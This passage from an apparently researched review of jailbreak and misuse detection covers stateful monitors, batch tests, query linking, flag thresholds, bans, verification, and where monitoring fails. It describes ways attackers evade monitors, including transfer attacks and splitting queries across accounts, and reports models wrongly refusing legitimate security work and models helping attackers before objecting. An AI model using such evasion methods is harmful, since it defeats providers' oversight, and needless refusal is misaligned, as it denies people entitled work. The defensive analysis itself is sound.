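The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At 100 to 1, the 99th percentile of time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps with the more sensitive stateful setting and 37.2 with a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. A missed campaign counted as lasting for the agent's whole run, so part of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns.

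For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the second model.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table shows the task getting harder, though it doesn't show the gap between the two monitors closing. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused something in roughly 3% of harmless conversations at a ratio of 10 to 1, and in 4.3% at 100 to 1. With more harmless traffic, more clusters probably collect a few moderately suspicious requests by chance. A real service can have a far higher ratio than 100 to 1.

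A provider would find the false alarms hard to accept. Even at a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of harmful conversations in the test. However, the test's rules were deliberately strict and banned exercises from hacking contests, which a real provider might allow.

In a two-month red-team exercise, six people who could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments made more than 100,000 attacks across 1,159 user IDs. Some of these were ordinary jailbreaks, which the monitor wasn't designed to catch. It flagged them more often as related activity built up in other sessions, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompts, even after switching user IDs. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

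Searches such as PAIR and TAP should leave a similar trail, since they build new candidates from old ones, but Brown and colleagues did not test the monitor against them. The red team also found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version checks a set of related clusters instead of one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

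### Comparing a batch with normal traffic

The clustering monitor depends on the standard monitor's scores, so if every request in a search scores close to zero, the cluster never triggers a review. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes a 2026 method that doesn't need such scores. It uses a two-sample test, a statistical comparison of two sets of data, to check whether a batch of incoming prompts as a whole differs from normal traffic.

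The provider needs a reference sample of prompts that contains no attacks. The test compares the target model's internal states for the batch with those for the reference sample. The test doesn't need examples of attacks, so it could detect new kinds.

Any two batches differ a little by chance, so the provider has to know how large a difference is unusual. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, explain one way to work this out, for a test they developed mainly for scientific data. The test statistic is

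t = 2 × max log [ L(batch | adjusted distribution) / L(batch | reference distribution) ]

The likelihood L measures how well a distribution explains the batch. The test adjusts the reference distribution to fit the batch as well as it can, and t is large if this improves the fit a lot. Before using the test, its operators record t for many anomaly-free batches. The p-value of a new batch is the share of these values that are higher than its own t. If 12 of 1,000 anomaly-free batches have a higher t, the p-value is 0.012. A provider that investigates only batches with a p-value below 0.01 can expect false alarms on about 1% of anomaly-free batches.

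The main difficulty is dilution. Suppose a simple test averages some measurement over a batch of n prompts. The measurement varies between normal prompts with a standard deviation of σ, and it is higher by δ for attack prompts. If the batch contains m attack prompts, they raise the average by mδ/n. The average itself varies by about σ/√n from batch to batch, so the size of the signal relative to the noise is

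mδ / (σ√n)

If δ equals σ, 100 attack prompts in a batch of 1,000 raise the average by 3.2 standard errors, which is easy to notice. In a batch of 100,000, the same 100 prompts raise it by only 0.3 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

A test can do much better if it checks for small regions where the batch has more prompts than expected. Suppose the 100 attack prompts fall in a region that normally contains one prompt in 1,000. A batch of 100,000 would normally have about 100 prompts there, with a standard deviation of about 10. The attack raises the count to about 200, which is ten standard deviations above normal.

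The provider doesn't know in advance where to look, and a test flexible enough to search everywhere will also find more accidental clumps. The test by Grosso and colleagues therefore uses only a handful of movable detectors, which start by covering broad regions and gradually narrow to places where the batch and the reference differ. In one experiment, the team mixed AI-generated lines, at shares from 2% to 20%, into samples of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and measured how often the test detected them.

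*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* reports significantly better detection than standard two-sample tests on a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3. The method also identifies which features of the internal states made the batch unusual. A provider needs this information to find which prompts in a batch of, say, 100,000 caused the alarm. Here, the features separated jailbreaks that put the request inside an elaborate structure from those that asked directly.

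An unusual batch isn't necessarily harmful, because exam season or a product launch can also change what people ask. The provider would have to update its reference sample to reflect such changes without letting attacks into it.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) applies similar statistics to a narrower question, whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a source the provider hasn't seen before. If P₁ to P_K are the known sources and Q_t is the source at time t, the test's starting assumption is

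H₀: Q_t is one of P₁, …, P_K

An attacker who switches between known sources doesn't trigger an alarm, but one who uses a new source should. The paper finds a trade-off between a detector that uses only the most recent prompts and one that uses the whole history. Presumably, older prompts can obscure a recent change, while a short window has too little data to reveal a weak change.

### Linking the queries in one session

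*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the relationships between queries as evidence, which a batch test does not do. The paper's system, AdvGuard, protects an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives the model. Attackers try to extract these instructions through repeated queries, much as they try to extract a forbidden answer in a jailbreak search.

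A classifier checks each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then embeds each remaining query and links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Linked queries form a component, whose score is the sum of its links' similarities. Thirty queries joined by 29 links with an average similarity of 0.8 would score 23.2, while two related questions would score less than 1. Harmless queries usually stay unlinked or form small components.

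When a component has at least 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with the others. If it is, a graph neural network examines the pattern of links, which the score doesn't capture. For example, five queries can form a chain, in which each one resembles the one before, or a star, in which four resemble the same original. Both have the same score if their links are equally strong. Neither shape proves an attack, since someone editing an essay can also produce a long chain. The network therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns tend to be attacks.

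One experiment added AdvGuard's stages one at a time and tested them on real multi-turn conversations mixed with attacks. The classifier for single queries alone caught 69% of attack queries and flagged 18.3% of harmless ones. Adding the links and the statistical test raised detection to 100% and reduced false positives to 6.7%, and adding the neural network reduced false positives further, to 3.2%. In the main tests, AdvGuard took an average of 33 milliseconds per query.

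Attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic in these tests, a much larger share than most services would see. Nayan and colleagues state that AdvGuard is not a general jailbreak detector, though they think the approach may extend to jailbreak searches. However, a search with the ten-query limit that Tan and colleagues used would end before reaching the 30 queries needed to start the analysis of links.

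### What each method stores and can miss

| Method | What the provider stores | Combines accounts? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user image history | Encodings of each user's recent pictures | No | An attack that continues on new accounts |
| Blacklight | Up to 50 hashes per picture, cleared every day or two | Yes | Queries with the same aim but different content |
| Clustering monitor | Cluster centroids and buffers of suspicious conversations | Yes | Requests that all look harmless or have little in common |
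| Two-sample test | An attack-free reference sample and the current batch | Yes, if the batch does | A small attack in a large batch |
| AdvGuard | The 20 highest-risk components in a session, with a reset about once a day | No | Short searches, or searches over several sessions |

An attacker can divide a search among several accounts, so the two methods that follow a single user or session cover only part of it. Combining data from different accounts makes this harder, but that does not establish how well it works against large numbers of accounts. It also requires the provider to compare different customers' queries. The clustering monitor is the most intrusive, because its second model has to read stored conversations from different users. Blacklight stores only hashes that reveal nothing readable about a picture, but this is possible only because it looks for near-copies.

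None of these methods can detect a search that never reaches the provider. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that their system cannot detect transfer attacks. Against a language model, a transfer attack may consist of a single prompt, which only a moderator that judges each query on its own might stop.

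## When should repeated flags cost a user the account?

Banning accounts too quickly locks out honest customers, but waiting too long gives a jailbreak search time to succeed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish the penalties they can impose, but not the number of flags that leads to each one.

### How flags become penalties

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the process in most detail. When an account reaches a risk threshold for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, automated systems, and sometimes a person, may examine its activity further. They look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of its requests, or invite the user to apply for a verified-access programme. It can also withdraw only the account's access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities.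 In the most worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account.

OpenAI lists trying to bypass safeguards as one of the reasons for a warning, and it can permanently close the account if violations continue after a warning. But it says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to permanent closure. The rules are harsher for someone who uses GPT-5 through another company's product, because if OpenAI blocks that person's identifier, it currently has no way to unblock it.

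Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and may ban them for repeated violations. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to customers who connect their own software to its models depend on the level of violations across the whole account. A few abusive users of a product could therefore lead Anthropic to warn the company that runs it.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists attempts to bypass safety protections as misuse, which the company detects with automated systems and human review. For developers who use its Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists steps that include an email asking what they are doing, temporary usage limits and a temporary suspension. On its cloud platform, Google can end a customer's access for recurring or severe abuse.

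These policies don't specify how long a flag counts against an account, or how much more a serious flag counts than a borderline one. OpenAI says its thresholds differ between products and change over time, and it reserves details that could help attackers for an internal report. Withholding them makes sense, because an attacker who knew that the tenth flag led to a ban could stop at nine. But honest users can't tell how close they are to a ban, and outsiders can't check whether the thresholds are reasonable.

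### One flag or three

Suppose a million honest accounts each send 50 queries a day, and the moderator flags 0.1% of harmless queries. If flags are independent, the chance that an account gets at least one flag in a day is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.88%

A provider that acted on a single flag would hit about 48,800 honest accounts a day. There are 19,600 ways to choose three queries out of 50, so the chance of exactly three flags is

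19,600 × 0.001³ × 0.999^47 ≈ 0.0019%

Four or more flags are so rare that they barely change the total. Acting on the third flag would affect about 19 accounts a day.

Suppose the moderator flags each query in a search with probability 0.6, which is within the range that OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard achieved on PAIR's finished prompts. The first flag then comes after 1.7 queries on average and the third after 5. Nearly 99% of searches reach the third flag within ten queries. Waiting for the third flag gives the attacker about three more queries, but it spares more than 99.9% of the honest accounts that the provider would have closed after a single flag.

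Flags also have to expire. An honest account in this example averages 1.5 false flags in 30 days. If the provider counted flags over the whole month, about 191,000 honest accounts would reach three flags.

### When flags cluster

False flags cluster on certain users because their work looks like misuse. Security researchers write exploits, biologists ask about pathogens, and content moderators paste in abusive text. With a wide safety margin, even more of this work is flagged.

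Suppose these specialists hold 1% of the accounts and the moderator flags 5% of their harmless queries. If it flags about 0.05% of everyone else's, the overall rate stays at 0.1%. Acting on three flags in a day would then affect about 4,600 honest accounts a day instead of 19, nearly all of them held by specialists. About 46% of the specialists would reach three flags on the first day, and 95% would do so on at least one of the first five days.

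A rate of 5% is plausible. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that the system allowed 95.3% of benign biology requests. The remaining 4.7% includes both refusals by the model and blocks by the moderators, so the share of flagged requests could be lower.

The moderator's misses can also cluster within a search, because the search's prompts resemble one another. Suppose the moderator flags 89% of queries in two-thirds of searches and only 2% in the rest. The average flag rate is still 60%, but the easily recognised searches reach a third flag after an average of 3.4 queries, while the others take an average of 150.

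| Flags needed | Honest accounts hit per day, independent flags | Honest accounts hit per day, clustered flags | Average queries in a search, independent flags | Average queries in a search, clustered flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,800 | 33,900 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 3 | 19 | 4,600 | 5 | 52 |
| 10 | Almost none | 2 | 17 | 174 |

Clustering reduces the number of honest accounts with at least one flag, because more of the false flags fall on the same people, but it greatly increases the number with three. The averages in the last column combine searches that the provider stops almost at once with searches that it may never stop. PAIR needed an average of 24 queries per success on GPT-4. Fewer than one search in a million would send that many queries without reaching a third flag if flags were independent, compared with about one in three if they were clustered.

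Clustering also changes who gets penalised. Suppose another 100 accounts each run a 24-query jailbreak search every day. If flags are independent, the provider penalises all 100 attackers and 19 honest accounts, so 84% of the penalised accounts are attackers. If flags are clustered, it penalises about 67 attackers and 4,600 honest accounts, so attackers make up only 1.4% of the total.

Requiring ten flags would protect nearly all the specialists. But it would rarely stop a search limited to ten queries, such as the one by Tan and colleagues, because the moderator would have to flag every query. The provider would catch such an attacker only if the flags added up over several harmful requests.

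The numbers for specialists are still based on the assumption that flags on the same account are independent. But according to *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an unofficial guide based on user reports from June 2026, one false flag in Anthropic's coding tool caused the system to block every later message in the session, even "hi". Any threshold based on the number of flagged messages would soon penalize the user for that single error.

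Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged messages would avoid this. It would still work against PAIR, which sends every candidate prompt in a new conversation, but it would work less well against an attack that escalates within one conversation.

### What a ban costs the attacker

A ban doesn't stop someone who can open another free account in a minute. PAIR sent GPT-4 about 120 queries for each jailbreak it found, so if each account were banned after five queries, the attacker would need 24 accounts per jailbreak. Opening them would take 24 minutes, but if each account required a different person's passport, the attacker would need 24 passports.

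*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains how a developer could measure this cost. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer mainly concerned about novices, which it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

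The developer suspends an account temporarily after repeated suspicious requests. If the requests continue, it warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to open a replacement account, and trying is likely to attract suspicion.

To measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. The red-teamers keep their accounts throughout, because real bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their recorded time. To decide how much to add, the developer has a separate team try to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal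 methods that the team can't try.

The safety case combines these results in one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests answered, and Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards. The project would therefore take r/Q days without them. E(r) is the extra time needed to get around the safeguards, including replacing banned accounts. p_pre gives the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives it with them. The equation means that an attacker facing safeguards needs E(r) more days to reach the same chance of success.

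For example, a novice who needs 60 answers and gets three a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If the novice were banned four times and took five days to replace each account, the project would take 40 days. If 30% of novices would keep going for 20 days but only 10% for 40, bans would reduce the number who finish by two-thirds.

The numbers in this example are made up, because Clymer and colleagues describe how to measure the time an attacker loses to a ban but don't report a measurement. Their model includes only time, but a ban can also cost an attacker money, and a report to the authorities could lead to prosecution.

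Bans could make the largest automated attacks more expensive. UK AISI sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers in its boundary-point attack. If every 100 queries had led to a ban, the attack would have used up 6,600 accounts. Even at $5 each, the accounts would have cost $33,000, more than a novice in the safety case has to spend.

Companies have started to make replacement accounts harder to get. OpenAI's *API organization verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which reposts a company statement. But in April 2026, Anthropic was introducing identity checks only for "certain capabilities", according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity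 verification to access certain capabilities*. A replacement account without those capabilities could be much easier to get.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

An honest user who loses an account can also lose months of work. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student wrote in June 2026 that a ban had cut off access to study notes, code and discussions of papers. The student said OpenAI had emailed other users banned at about the same time to admit a mistake, but had left the student's own appeals unanswered for days.

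Other users complain that an appeal didn't tell them what they had done wrong. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that OpenAI closed their organisation on March 30, 2026, and rejected the appeal within a day without naming a violation. In July, another user reported in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI had replied to an appeal by upholding a "warning", although the account was completely closed.

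These forum posts give only the users' side and can't show how common such mistakes are. Anthropic publishes totals, and the table combines those in *System Trust and Reporting* with those in two earlier editions, one from August 2025 and one for the second half of that year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
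| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Either a larger share of the people who appealed had been banned by mistake, or Anthropic became more willing to correct its mistakes. The totals cover every kind of ban, including bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many people lost accounts over flagged prompts.

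They don't show the number of wrongful bans either. The owners of about 96.5% of the accounts banned in the first half of 2026 did not appeal. Many of them probably knew they had broken the rules, but an honest person with a free account may also find it easier to switch to another service. Banned users can still log in to export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

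Graduated penalties reduce the harm from mistaken flags. A provider could respond to three flags by watching the account more closely or blocking a wider range of requests, then lift the restriction if no more flags followed. An honest specialist would go without some answers for a while but keep the account. Stricter blocking could also disrupt an attacker's search long before a ban.

A person should review the user's record before a ban. The reviewer may be able to distinguish a biologist whose flagged questions concern different parts of a research project from a jailbreak search that keeps returning to one forbidden request. Automatically linking similar queries would help the reviewer find the pattern.

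In the clustered example, about 4,700 accounts reach three flags each day, including the attackers'. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 390 hours a day, or nearly 50 full-time reviewers. If people reviewed only the accounts with ten flags, they would see very few honest users, but they would miss short searches.

Human review also means that employees read customers' conversations. Google says its contracts with some cloud customers give it no right to do this for its most advanced models. In those cases, Google has to rely on automated checks or ask the customer what happened.

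### Verified access and its price

Three flags mean different things on different accounts. Suppose one account in 10,000 is running a search, and an account has just had three of five queries flagged. If it belongs to a biologist, the odds that it is running a search are about

(1/10,000) × (0.6/0.05)³ × (0.4/0.95)² ≈ 0.03

The first fraction is the share of accounts running a search. The others compare how likely a search and a biologist are to produce three flagged and two unflagged queries. Together they give a probability of about 3% that the account is running a search. If the moderator flagged only 0.05% of a user's harmless queries, the same record would make a search almost certain.

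Providers can use this difference only if they know what a user does. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer looser restrictions to people who prove who they are and explain their work.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. The middle level is for organisations whose staff test systems by attacking them, and it requires evidence such as professional certifications. The highest is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on lowest-level applications in two days and middle-level ones in two weeks, though high demand was delaying the middle-level decisions.

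OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of the tasks in a test that involved writing code to demonstrate a software flaw when it had Daybreak Blue, one of the programme's access levels, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards. The difference shows how much legitimate security work the ordinary safeguards prevent. OpenAI also runs a programme for biology, but only for organisations.

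If 80% of the specialists in the example joined such a programme and the provider stopped applying the three-flag rule to them, the rule would affect about 920 honest accounts a day instead of 4,600. The provider would still have to monitor the verified accounts, since an attacker could steal one. Content moderators would not fit either kind of programme.

Verification also burdens honest users. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds these images, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page didn't state how long Persona would keep them.

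The Cyber Verification Program also generally requires users to let Anthropic retain their data, which is difficult for a company with confidential code. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain Claude models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control.

Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported getting into Anthropic's programme immediately, but OpenAI rejected their application even though the ID check had succeeded. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work, even for approved users. It can also withdraw access. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

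Some people won't apply at all. In November 2026, the engineer behind the blog ./techtipsy asked Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one and helped fix it, but then a safeguard stopped the work. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) objects to the identity check, the wait and the data retention. Anthropic hadn't banned the engineer, but it still lost the work to an open-weight model, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

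## Where does interception fail, and what can the defender still do?

Interception only works on queries that reach the provider and look suspicious. An attacker who searches on a different model sends the provider few queries, and one who uses many accounts leaves little evidence on each. Other attackers run an open-weight model privately or ask directly for what they want.

### Searches that run on another model

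The transfer attack by Mu and colleagues ran its search on a local model and sent the target only three finished prompts per harmful request. The attack counted as a success if any of the three worked.

| Attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Success rate | Flagged queries per harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 84% | 27.4 |
| Transfer attack, most successful version | 92% | 3.1 |
| Transfer attack, least detectable version | 80% | 1.5 |

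The most successful version has a low count because it sends few harmful prompts, not because it hides them well. Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of its finished prompts but only counted them, so the target still answered. If Prompt Guard had blocked everything it flagged, the success rate would have fallen from 92% to about zero. Prompt Guard flagged about half of the finished prompts from the least detectable version. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing to prevent detection at this last step.

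Flag counts this low matter most for an attacker with only one or two questions. A novice who wanted three answers a day would still trigger about 4.5 flags on the first day, enough for a three-flag rule to act. The same applies to searches that need few queries, such as the ten-query search by Tan and colleagues.

The attack's success rate also depended heavily on its target. Against GPT-4o mini, the version that had reached 92% succeeded on 2% of requests, and the best version succeeded on 50%. On StrongReject, a set of more specific and realistic requests, no version succeeded more than 5% of the time.

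Published jailbreaks tend to do worse on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found this trend most clearly within a single model family. It counted only complete answers to the original request as successes, and by that standard several attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. Some of their prompts had drifted so far from the original request that the model answered a different question. Some small models couldn't follow the more complicated prompts, so a low success rate wasn't always a sign of good safety training.

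Attacks can also transfer more easily in one direction than the other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but attacks that broke the weakest model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

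The competition tested indirect prompt injections, so its figures may not hold for jailbreaks. If jailbreaks behave similarly, an attacker who wants to break a robust model has to search on another robust model. Many robust models are closed, so the attacker's queries still go through a provider, though a different one. Companies therefore have a reason to share the attacks they detect. After the competition, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the US and UK government testers received the full data.

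An attacker can also look for a model that resembles the target and test jailbreaks on it first. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in pairs. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and none of the highly similar pairs showed weak transfer. A company that publishes the weights of a model closely related to its commercial one may therefore be giving attackers a good model to practise on.

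Wherever the search takes place, the finished prompt and the reply still pass through the target's moderators. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and notes that most do not defeat current production classifiers. It also warns developers not to assume that a jailbreak makes a model less capable. A prompt that gets past the moderators may produce an answer as good as the model's normal ones.

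### Activity divided among accounts

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how well a provider can detect a group of cooperating accounts from their queries alone. The attackers in this study collect a model's answers in bulk to train a cheaper copy, which is called distillation or model extraction, rather than search for jailbreaks. In 2026, Anthropic reported distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

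Khilar hid 50 cooperating accounts among real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. Together, the 50 accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages, then tested the final version once, on 17 later weeks of data not used to design it.

The monitor works in four steps:

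1. It summarises the topics that each account asks about.
2. It compares them with normal traffic from the preceding four weeks.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way.
4. It raises an alarm if the group is more unusual than nearly all the groups it found in past weeks.

Three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the test weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none in earlier tests. When the campaign disguised its queries, one version still caught it in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test, but the other two never did.

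Detection is difficult because ordinary users also act alike. A homework deadline, for example, can send hundreds of students to the same problem. The monitor notices a campaign only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Suppose a harmless group that looks exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. The chance of catching the campaign in a given week is then at most

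α / π

With α at 1% and π at 10%, even a perfect monitor could catch the campaign only one week in ten.

If the campaign differs slightly from normal traffic, the provider can accumulate evidence. The best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how much the monitor's scores in weeks with the campaign differ from those in weeks without it. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks.

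The test conditions favoured the monitor. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test, but they would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. In separate tests where the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Interfering with the monitor's record of normal traffic also cut the best version's detection rate from 98% to 32%, so Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of it. The monitor also can't identify why accounts act alike. When a harmless customer used ten accounts to run a standard set of test questions, it raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version.

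Per-account monitoring has the same weakness against jailbreak searches, though its detection rates can't be assumed to apply to them. PAIR uses roughly 120 queries per jailbreak on GPT-4. Split among 50 accounts, that would be two or three queries each, and Khilar's monitor ignores accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week. A monitor that needs a week of data is also too slow to stop a search that can finish in minutes.

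How much an attacker loses by evading the monitor also depends on the goal. In Khilar's tests, campaigns that evaded every version of the monitor gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign did. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer might lose nothing by spreading the queries thinly.

Jailbreak searches are easier for the provider to spot than extraction, because most of their queries contain a recognisable harmful request, while extraction queries usually look harmless. The provider can therefore start from its moderator's scores, as the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues does, instead of finding the accounts by topic alone.

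Defenders can detect cooperating accounts much more effectively if they have already found some by other means, such as payment details. When Khilar's method started with 30% of the cooperating accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them, although this test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and could set its thresholds with hindsight. A shared prompt can also connect accounts. Khilar describes a campaign of more than 3,500 accounts and 151 million exchanges that Anthropic linked because every account used the same fixed prompt. Attackers who use one jailbreak template on many accounts would leave the same kind of evidence.

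### Models without a provider

Nobody can intercept queries to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine. Attackers can also cheaply retrain such a model to stop refusing, and some models refuse very little even without retraining. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, completed more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with minimal prompting.

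An attacker still has a reason to use a monitored model if it is more capable. To test this, the same study used 50 biology questions that two open-weight models usually got wrong and that strong, safety-trained models usually refused. An unmonitored weak model and a monitored strong one, used together, answered 46% of the questions correctly when the strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% when it was o3. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the incentive to use a monitored model shrinks as open-weight models improve.

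A service that claims to run its own model may depend on a commercial provider. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service that advertises itself as independent, uses jailbroken commercial models. The providers of those models can inspect its traffic and close its accounts. Google says it disables accounts associated with malicious users and continues to make its models harder to misuse.

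### Misuse without a search

Many attackers don't need a jailbreak search. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes attackers' prompt logs using files from computers that ran AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, and most of the models they used were closed, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

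Talos found no sophisticated techniques for getting past safeguards. Most of the attackers persuaded the model to help in ordinary conversation, and the safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. A monitor that looks for near-identical prompts or dozens of refusals would find little evidence in many such conversations.

Some models objected only after they had already helped. One attacker used a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly as the real purpose became clear, but by then it had delivered the basic tools. The attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could join an attack. A provider that reviews the whole conversation after such a refusal can still close the account, but the attacker keeps the software.

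Other refusals were inconsistent. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it helped the same user try to guess passwords. Some of this user's work looked like legitimate security testing, which shows how hard a single request can be to judge. A provider that compared the sessions could notice the conflict and ask for proof of authorisation.

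A firm refusal can also drive an attacker to another model. One attacker spent a long time trying and failing to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In at least one resulting attack, the attacker copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

These cases can't show how often safeguards fail, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and an attacker who gave up after an early block would have left little for Talos to find. But most of the models were closed, so the providers could have inspected many of the same conversations, and the difficulty was in recognising misuse.

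Blocking more cybersecurity requests would also obstruct the people who defend against attacks. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was breached in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the company's response, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. Verified access could reduce this problem, but a security team would need to arrange it before an emergency.

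### Learning from reused jailbreaks

Finding a jailbreak takes work, so attackers reuse and share those that succeed. Each use gives the provider another chance to detect it. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 6,000 queries to find. If the attacker uses it for 600 harmful requests, the search averages ten queries per request. If the provider blocks it after 20 uses, the average rises to 300.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a moderator could learn to block a new jailbreak. They used six black-box attack methods, including PAIR, and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then generated 1,000 similar prompts per method, covering many different harmful requests. The best defence was an input filter, Llama Guard 2, retrained on these prompts and ordinary user queries.

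The retrained moderator cut the success rate of the same attack methods by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would work at most 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% in an unseen variant. Without the generated prompts, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when the team used all of them. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

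The target models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are now old. The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the reply. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response works only if the provider detects new jailbreaks and updates its defences quickly, and if a few successes do little harm. If one answer could cause a disaster, the provider can't wait to learn from it. By the time Anthropic trained a classifier on the Fable 5 bypass in June 2026, it had already switched the model off for everyone.

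A provider also has to update the moderator as jailbreaks change. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks covering ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts, using human-checked labels. Each week, the detector classified the new prompts, and the team retrained it using its verdicts as labels.

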